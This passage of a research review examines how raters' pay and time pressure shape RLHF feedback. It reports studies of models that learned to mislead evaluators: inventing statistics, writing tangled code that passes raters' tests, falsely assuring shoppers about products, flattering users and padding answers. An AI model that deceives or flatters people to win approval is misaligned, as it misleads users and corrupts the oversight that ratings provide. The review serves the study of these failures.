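Working conditions in online trials are closer to those of raters, with brief tasks, low pay and an employer the worker never meets. Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when they were paid more for each one, but didn't do them any better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

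The pay scheme made more difference than the amount of pay. In Mason and Watts's word puzzles, workers who earned money only for finishing a whole puzzle did better work for less pay than those who earned money for each word. Mason and Watts call the first scheme a quota, but it differs from the quotas that raters face. The puzzle workers had to find a complete set of correct answers, which a program can verify, while raters with a daily quota of comparisons only have to finish them.

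Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial and social incentives on a content analysis task, and most made little difference. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, point out that only four of the schemes tied pay to performance, and that these put just 3 cents at stake on top of a 30-cent payment. Of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers clearly improved accuracy. Such a penalty makes sense if people make different mistakes, but it punishes a rater who checks an answer and finds it false when most others prefer it because it is fluent.

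Ho and colleagues then ran their own trials. In the first, 1,000 workers looked for typos in an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20. Everyone earned 50 cents for the article however long they took, so even workers without a bonus were on a piece rate. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more on average than those without a bonus. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally did equally well, but cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 for those who had to earn it.

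The size of the bonus mattered. A bonus of 5 cents had no visible effect, and across all the amounts tested, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar. This could explain the weak results in Shaw, Horton and Chen's trial. Yin and colleagues had found that larger bonuses worked no better than smaller ones, but even their smallest bonus was four times the basic payment, and they had no comparison group without a bonus.

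The target mattered less, within limits. Workers did about as well with a target of 25% of the typos as with 75%, but a target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some gave up. Workers with a fixed target of five typos found 1.9 fewer than workers whose target was 25% of the typos that others had found. These targets were almost the same, since the article had 20 typos, but workers didn't know the total, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe. If raters face a similar choice, a rule such as "check at least one claim" could lead some of them to check exactly one.

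The effect of the unconditional bonus is harder to explain, because workers could have taken the extra dollar and done no more. Ho and colleagues think workers feared losing it. On Mechanical Turk, an employer can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. To test this explanation, they guaranteed some workers their basic payment for finding a single typo. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. So even an ordinary piece rate can encourage care if workers believe someone will judge the result. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this effect of higher pay because their tasks were easy or their instructions had already made clear what acceptable work looked like.

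A similar expectation may explain why piece rates sometimes improve quality. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in which temporary workers paid a piece rate did better work than those paid a flat wage. The paper's explanation is that new workers don't know how well an employer can monitor them, and assume that one who pays by the piece must be good at it. Raters on a long project have time to learn how well they are monitored, and if nobody ever questions their choices, they may stop expecting anyone to.

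### When more effort doesn't help

Bonuses can't improve work that is already as good as the worker can make it. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks to see whether a $1 bonus helped mainly on those where spending more time was associated with better results.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did the bonus improve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos in an article | Yes, by 0.42 typos per extra minute | Yes |
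| Spotting differences between 20 pairs of pictures | Yes, by 0.17 correct pairs per extra minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | Not detectably overall |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No |

Bonuses did not improve work on the last two tasks, for different reasons. Workers already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, so there was little to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but they probably could not have made out most of the rest however many times they listened.

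Rating includes some tasks where more effort helps and others where it may not. A rater who looks up the opening date of the Suez Canal will almost certainly do better than one who guesses. A generalist choosing between two proofs in advanced mathematics may do no better after an hour than after five minutes, in which case a bonus would be wasted. The evidence on judgement tasks is more limited, but it agrees with the typo trial. In an early study by Harris, which Ho and colleagues cite, bonuses for good performance led workers to judge the relevance of résumés more accurately and spend more time doing so.

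Ho and colleagues recommend running a small fixed-price pilot before paying bonuses, to see whether slower workers do better. This test could mislead an employer of raters if everyone in the pilot skims. Those who take longer may only be rereading, and a well-written false answer looks just as convincing the second time. The employer would conclude that extra effort doesn't help, even though checking the answers would have helped. A better pilot would record whether raters opened a source, ran the code or redid the calculation.

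### Patent examiners with less time

The closest natural experiment concerns patent examiners, who search for evidence against an application before deciding whether to approve it. US examiners get less time for each application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

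This is closer to false acceptance than a defect in a clock is, because the examiner approves something that a fuller search might have ruled out. Following the same examiners over time also rules out the possibility that senior examiners had always been more lenient. However, promotion changes the time allowance along with experience, pay and independence, and any of these could affect an examiner's decisions. Examiners also spend hours on an application, not minutes, so we can learn little about raters from the size of the effect.

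Time pressure pushed examiners towards approval partly because refusing an application is more work, since the examiner has to find grounds and explain them. A rater who grades a single answer may face the same pressure if the form asks for an explanation only when something is wrong. This particular pressure doesn't arise when a rater compares two answers, because choosing either one takes a single click.

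### Which kinds of rating are most at risk

Comparisons that depend on a fact have both features linked to lower quality in these trials. More effort would often change the verdict, as it did in the typo trial, and the employer can't easily see that the effort is missing, as in the Fujian factories. Judgements of style are less at risk, because a reviewer can read the same two answers and see whether the choice was reasonable. Code falls in between, because running it can reveal a mistake with little effort, but only if someone has written a test for that mistake.

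An employer could probably improve raters' work by making them expect to be judged, even without changing the piece rate. But raters will then take care over whatever they think the reviewer looks at. In the typo and data-entry trials, this was accuracy. If the reviewer also skims, the safest way to pass is to choose the answer that sounds better and write a tidy reason for it.

It is less certain how long these effects last. The typo trials took each worker only minutes and the factory trial took three days. Raters, however, may work on a project for weeks and learn how often anyone catches a mistake. Over that time, a pay scheme can also change who does the work. Guiteras and Jack found that offering higher piece rates didn't attract more productive bean sorters, but people with professional qualifications have more choice of work and may respond differently.

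A direct test would randomly assign raters to hourly pay or a piece rate and give them comparisons in which the better-written answer is false. It would need to log their searches as well as their choices, because some raters will already know the fact and pick the true answer without checking.

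## Experiments on hurried judgement and fluent falsehoods

In theory, a rater who skims and picks the more fluent answer does more harm than one who guesses at random. Psychologists have studied parts of this habit for decades, mostly using trivia statements and news headlines, with mixed results. Two studies of people judging AI answers found clearer effects of tone and length.

### Why a quick judgement leans on style

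A rater can see an answer's length, layout, grammar and tone within seconds, but has to know or look up whether the Suez Canal opened in 1859 or 1869. A rater with no time to search still has to choose, and so relies on a first impression of the text.

In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains why that impression tends to favour a smooth answer. People judging whether a claim is true consider whether it fits what they know, is consistent and plausible, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can answer each of these questions by working through the details, which takes effort, or by noticing how easily they took the claim in. Easy reading counts in a claim's favour on all five questions, so considering more of them doesn't correct the mistake.

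Treating easily processed statements as true is a shortcut that often works. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn it from experience, because such statements tend to be true. When an experiment's training phase reversed that relationship, people's judgements reversed too. Chatbots weaken the relationship because they can write false sentences as fluently as true ones. But raters who mostly see fluent, accurate answers have little reason to stop relying on fluency.

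### Ease of reading and repetition

In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others were in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the fainter statements true at about the chance rate, and the clearer ones true more often. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13).

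The effect of colour contrast on judged truth may not be reliable either. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that did not find it. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

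The results may conflict because the effect depends on how carefully people are thinking. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, asked some students for their first impression of each statement and others for a careful judgement. Half of each group also had to keep a string of eight characters in mind. In the colour experiment, students who gave first impressions rated the clearer statements slightly truer than the less clear ones (4.21 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). Those who judged carefully and without distraction rated the clearer statements less true, perhaps because they noticed the colours and overcorrected. They took about 10.6 seconds per statement, twice as long as undistracted students giving first impressions. The experiment had only 62 participants in four groups, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies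 on it.

The evidence that repetition makes statements seem true is stronger than the evidence for colour. In a second experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 113 students heard a list of statements and then judged a mixture of old and new ones. They called 78% of the repeated statements true, compared with 44% of the new ones. The gap was 25 percentage points among students who judged carefully and without distraction, and between 34 and 40 in the other groups, so careful thought reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Nobody in these experiments looked anything up, and the results don't show whether the careful students were more accurate.

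Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies of repetition with 31,184 participants. They found clear signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After they corrected for this, repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.37). They cite studies in which the effect persisted even when people were rewarded for accuracy or tested on facts they already knew. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report that the effect disappears when readers concentrate on accuracy. These results may be compatible, because Ye and colleagues find that the effect depends a good deal on what people do when they first see a claim, and people who are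 paid for accuracy only later may already have absorbed the claim.

Raters can see the same claim many times, especially if they rank several answers from one model. If six of nine answers say the Suez Canal opened in 1859, the wrong date may start to look familiar. This extrapolates from trivia experiments, in which people usually had no source to consult.

Colour is also a poor stand-in for good writing. A polished answer is easy to read, but it also has reasons, structure and a confident tone, so it could have a much larger effect than a blue typeface.

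### Belief under interruption and time pressure

Other researchers have tested whether hurried people tend to believe whatever they read. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people accept every claim as they understand it and reject the false ones in a second step. If so, interrupting people before the second step should leave them believing false claims. The researchers gave people true and false statements and interrupted them on some trials. The interruptions made people more likely to judge false statements to be true.

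Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, went on to study decisions based on false information. In two experiments, people recommended prison sentences after reading crime reports that included statements labelled as false. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look better. When readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in a passing string of numbers, the harsher sentence was nearly twice as long as the milder one. These figures come from an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In a third experiment, which used time pressure instead of distraction, false information also influenced how much people liked a student.

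These readers knew which statements were false, or could have known from the labels. The experiments show that hurried people can fail to use a correction they have already received. Raters have no such labels, so a rater who skims never gets the correction.

Later work also limits the claim that people believe everything at first. In *Plausibility matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated one of the 1990 experiments in a preregistered study and added statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start. On this evidence, a hurried rater would probably reject an answer that dated the Suez Canal to 1359, but the mistaken date 1859 is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

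In a direct test, a time limit modestly reduced people's accuracy in judging news headlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 16 true and 16 false headlines, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Those with no limit were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for those who had to answer within six seconds, a difference of about one extra mistake in 32 headlines. Both groups were more inclined to call headlines false than true, and the time limit didn't detectably change that.

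This is mildly reassuring, but the limit took away very little time. In a pilot study without a limit, people typically needed 6.9 seconds. The experiment measured the effect of having slightly more time to think, whereas a rater who skims skips several minutes of searching.

Sultan and colleagues also describe a study by Bago and colleagues in which people first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a memory task, then reconsidered with no time limit or distraction. Their second answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. So hurry and distraction together did favour falsehoods in this study. The memory task may explain the difference. Raters also have a lot to keep in mind when they switch between instructions, questions and two long answers.

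### Factual errors that raters missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied a task much closer to the work of rating. They collected AI answers to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive and others cautious. Online workers viewed the answers in pairs and marked each for seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes. The researchers told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, then carefully marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

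| Tone of the answers | Answers with a factual error, according to online workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers | Workers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The workers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the opposite of what the researchers found. A reward model trained on the workers' marks could therefore give the highest scores to the least accurate style. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. These figures exclude answers that refused the request.

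Some of these percentages are based on few answers. If the researchers' sample was spread evenly over the five styles, each style had about 60 answers, and the 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 14 and six or seven answers with errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to attribute to chance.

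The workers' figures may also understate how many errors individuals noticed. Hosking and colleagues combined several workers' marks on each answer by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person spotted would usually go uncounted. Employers who settle disagreements by majority vote would also miss such errors.

The workers weren't simply careless. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, workers rated it below its neighbour more than 97% of the time. An employer relying on such attention checks would have concluded that nearly everyone was doing the job properly. But the workers also marked these misplaced answers down for factual errors, even though putting an answer under the wrong question doesn't make its facts wrong. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgement of its facts.

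Pay may help to explain what went wrong. Workers received 60p for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median earnings were above £13 an hour. A typical worker must have spent less than two minutes and 46 seconds on each pair, looking for seven kinds of error in each answer and giving an overall score. The Japanese fact-checkers described earlier needed about three minutes for a single claim. But Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the pay or record searches, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a piece rate from that of a lack of skill or interest.

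A confident tone misled the workers, but complex language did not. By the researchers' count, answers in complex language had somewhat fewer factual errors than answers in simple language, and workers reported similar error rates for both. Across answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This figure alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive for other reasons.

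### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Length can have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions. The researchers told people judging the trivia not to look up the answers, so that part of the study is a fairly pure test of skimming.

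For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanation that came with each answer. With GPT-3.5, one of the three models they used, long explanations had a median length of 115 words and short ones had a median of 34. A third version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long.

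Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two. A rater who chose between answers this way would do little better than chance, though in a real comparison both answers address the same question, which may make the choice easier.

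Participants who doubted the model's answer without checking it did no better than if they had trusted it. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants had no training in the subjects, so experts might have done better.

The style of an answer can help people judge it if the style matches the model's internal confidence. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. In a simulation, Steyvers and colleagues kept only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, and people's judgements became more accurate. Training could undo this benefit if raters consistently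 mark down answers that express uncertainty.

Both studies used older models. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, so the error rates are out of date. However, the tendency to trust a confident or detailed answer comes from the readers, so it may well persist. Newer chatbots' better writing could even make their remaining errors harder to notice.

### When a time limit does no harm

Time limits can improve judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had online workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, then compared the results with editors' judgements. Limiting the time for each document made the work cheaper and improved its overall quality, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. The limit may have kept workers' attention on the task or stopped them from second-guessing a sound first impression.

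The result is a good reason not to assume that slow raters are careful. But a worker judging relevance has both the topic and the document on the screen, and often needs only the gist of the document. The same 30 seconds wouldn't be enough to read a 500-word AI answer, let alone look up a claim in it.

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers did better on some kinds of error than others, partly depending on where the evidence was. These figures are for answers written in an ordinary tone.

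| Kind of error | What a rater needs in order to spot it | Found by workers | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The answer | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Irrelevant material | The answer and the request | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Misstating information in the request | A close comparison of the answer with the request | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Factual error | Knowledge of the subject, or an outside source | 4.3% | 20.3% |

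Workers reported about three-fifths as many cases of repetition and irrelevance as the researchers did, but only a third as many misstatements and a fifth as many factual errors. Workers agreed with each other more on whether an answer had refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

Workers also missed most of the misstatements, such as a figure changed from the article, even though they had the article to check against. To catch such an error, a rater has to find the right sentence in the article and compare it with the summary, and nothing in a fluent summary shows that this is necessary. Mathematical proofs and code are hard to check for the same reason. Every step may be on the screen, but following the steps takes much longer than seeing that they are neatly set out.

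A short time limit is therefore least risky for judgements of tone, format, refusal and relevance, and most risky for long summaries, unfamiliar facts, calculations and code. Expertise reduces the risk for some items. A historian of Egypt, for example, may recognise a wrong date for the Suez Canal at once. Expertise helps less with a new statistic or an invented quotation, which even an expert would have to look up.

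Raters comparing two answers can see where they disagree, which people judging a single answer can't do. If one answer gives 1859 and the other 1869, the rater knows exactly what to check, and one search will settle it. But if both give 1859, nothing on the screen prompts a search, and the rater will probably choose between them on style.

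## Experiments on models trained to win raters' approval

In the experiments on hurried judgement, people rated a fixed set of answers, but in RLHF the answers change in response to the ratings. If raters can't check the answers, a chatbot may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. Researchers have tested this by training models on approval, or on a stand-in for it, and comparing the results with the facts.

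### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known correct answers. On the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On the coding task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

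Raters judged each model's work from before and after the approval training, without knowing which version had produced it. The 35 raters on the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests.

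The team carried out three training runs, which differed in what earned a reward:

- In one reading run, the reward model learned from people's earlier judgements of arguments about such passages.
- In the other reading run, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
- In the coding run, a program earned a reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The team had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, and raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

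| Training run | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, after training | Rise in percentage points | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Code, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

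Training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain why those rates rose. The sampling plan implies about 100 such questions in each run. With the reward model based on earlier judgements, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

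Between 71% and 76% of raters on the reading task made more mistakes with the trained model, as did nine of the ten raters on the coding task. A few gullible raters therefore can't explain the result.

### How the trained models won approval

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the trained version made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. It also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the mistake easier to notice. After training, the model's arguments were consistent and their reasoning errors were subtler.

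On the coding task, the trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The starting model divided its program into clear parts, so the mistake was easy to find by reading. The trained model's programs were more tangled, which led raters to rely on tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

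Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had raters judge the models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. These models became more accurate, and raters' false acceptance rate rose much less than after approval training. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, caused most of the problem.

However, raters' approval of the more accurate models rose only slightly on one task and fell on the other. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure. A company that compared these models by approval alone could have picked the misleading model.

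### What the raters' time and pay can explain

Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct judgements. On the reading task, a correct judgement earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Raters there used the full three minutes whichever version of the model they were judging. On the coding task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. So rushing doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong answers from the trained model.

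The bonus gave raters little reason to work hard. A rater who guessed immediately would have earned $2.25 per answer on average, while one who worked for three minutes earned about $2.36 before the model's training and $2.12 after it, at the error rates in the table's first row. Raters kept reading anyway, perhaps because they were conscientious or wanted to keep the job. The team had hired 45 people and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those who did badly or agreed blindly with the model.

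Raters could not have fully checked an answer in the time allowed, whatever bonus they were offered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so a rater had time for perhaps a fifth of it. The task resembled a job with decent pay per item and a strict time limit, and it shows that paying for accuracy may not be enough to get answers fully checked under such a limit.

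On the coding task, the bonuses rewarded raters for claiming certainty. A rater earned $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for admitting doubt. A rater who was only guessing would therefore average $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading much into the confidence ratings.

The experiment didn't vary raters' time limits or pay, so it can't show how much either matters. A longer limit might have prevented most of the mistakes or very few. The experiment also doesn't show that hurried ratings taught the models to mislead. One of the reading runs relied on judgements from people who had no time limit, so models can learn to mislead without hurried training labels.

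The coding run used no human ratings in training. Passing the two simplest tests was a reasonable substitute, since it correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with raters' verdicts less strongly (0.49). The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A larger model might find the correct answer more often, or argue better for a wrong one.

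### The dispute over the reading task

In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training was too unusual to support a conclusion about RLHF in general. They examined the code and found that the reward model on the reading task did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

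The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to settle the question, so in most cases the model could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When they re-ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the trained models gave one letter, A or B, as the answer to about 98% of questions.

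They then corrected the Chatbot Arena run by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and asking it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened or removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result also depended on the older model or its instructions.

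In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also said that shortening texts is common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this and describes its training as standard. The people who made the earlier judgements had plenty of time, but Chandna and colleagues add that these people couldn't read the whole passage either, although they did have a tool that confirmed quotations.

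The reply makes the reading task more relevant to hurried rating but also shows how extreme it was. This reward model couldn't check anything, which even a rater with three minutes can do to some extent. Most chatbots can also read the document they are answering questions about. The original run gave no access to the evidence, and the repaired run gave full access. Neither team tested the cases in between, where raters check some of the answers.

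The reward model in the repaired run had learned from human preferences, but it still raised accuracy once it was given the passage. A reward model that can compare an answer with its source may therefore make up for some of the checking that raters skip. This is one result with one model, and this approach wouldn't help where the source isn't supplied, as with the opening date of the Suez Canal.

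Much of the original study still holds after the critique. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with human raters, so they didn't overturn the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. They re-ran only one of the three training runs. On the coding task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

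### Rating an answer before the facts come out

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices. The assistant can see the product details, which sometimes don't mention the feature.

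When the cheapest product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time after training on the shopper's satisfaction. When the details didn't mention the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. An AI judge classified the claims. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts, but its claims depended on them far less than before.

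The change was much smaller outside the kind of shop conversation the model had trained on. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unsupported claims, became 8% to 10% more frequent, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop.

The models came from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the shopper and gave all the feedback. The results therefore show what happens when an evaluator judges by the conversation without seeing the facts, and they are only indirect evidence about human raters.

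*RLHS* also compared two versions of the training, in which the simulated shopper gave feedback either straight after the conversation or after finding out whether the purchase had the feature. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting assistants and rate it out of five, both before and after learning what they had bought.

| Result with human shoppers | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on feedback after the outcome |
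|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A rater could not have told from the conversation alone which one was misleading. This is the clearest evidence here that delaying a verdict until the facts are in can change what a model learns, although the experiment compared having no knowledge of the outcome with having some, and did not compare short and long time limits. Shoppers soon learn the truth once they buy the product, but with most chatbot answers, nobody finds out unless someone spends the time to check.

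### How a small preference for length grows

Studies from 2023 had already traced how a weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. The preference for longer answers is the easiest to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer won between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time in three sets of comparisons. The lowest figure came from WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 comparisons by human raters.

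Even that slight preference had a large effect. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, although it predicted raters' choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. Training against those scores lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length and found that length accounted for about 98% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 73% on a set of synthetic conversations and 47% on technical questions.

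The reward model seems to have favoured longer answers because length was easy to learn. It had trouble predicting most of the comparisons. When it was confident, it tended to favour the longer answer, including in most of the cases it got wrong. Raters may have had many good reasons for their choices, but reasons that vary between questions are harder to learn than length.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, almost as often as answers from ordinary training (58%). The judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have changed more than the word count.

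Longer answers can also be better. For technical questions, Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers before training the reward model. The chatbot then wrote shorter answers, and simulated judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same correction produced a reward model that did little better than chance. This could happen if length is most of what raters' choices have in common, because the correction would leave the model little to learn from.

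### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the same process behind flattery in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human feedback data for 23 features, such as being truthful or assertive, and measured which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no feature shifted the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

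Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. They showed raters one answer that supported the user's mistake and one that corrected it with an explanation. Raters weren't allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the supportive answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model scored the supportive answer higher 95% of the time. Raters who write one-line corrections of polished falsehoods may therefore teach the model less than they expect.

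Some forms of flattery increased during Claude 2's training on this reward model and others didn't, and Claude 2 already flattered users before that stage began. This pattern fits the theoretical result by Shapira and colleagues that training amplifies whichever way the raters lean, because raters can lean differently on different kinds of questions.

Later work also finds that raters' preference for validating answers is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's data and a third collection. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This counts against the idea that human feedback teaches flattery in all cases, since a rater who prefers agreement with a correct user is doing the job well.

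A model may flatter users even if its raters didn't reward flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a training set whose chosen and rejected answers came from different AI models. The set contained almost no examples of a user correcting a fact. When only one of two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Training on the data could still make a model more likely to agree with users, depending on which pair of models had written the answers. The tendency seems to have spread through many differences between the texts, each too small for a rater to notice.

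Companies also train on feedback from ordinary users, who have no quota but seldom check answers either. Chandna and colleagues accept that this training has led commercial chatbots to mislead people, and they distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. To blame such a failure on raters' working conditions, a company would need to re-examine the raters' comparisons to see whether those who had time to check chose differently.

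## Reports from working raters, their employers and the courts

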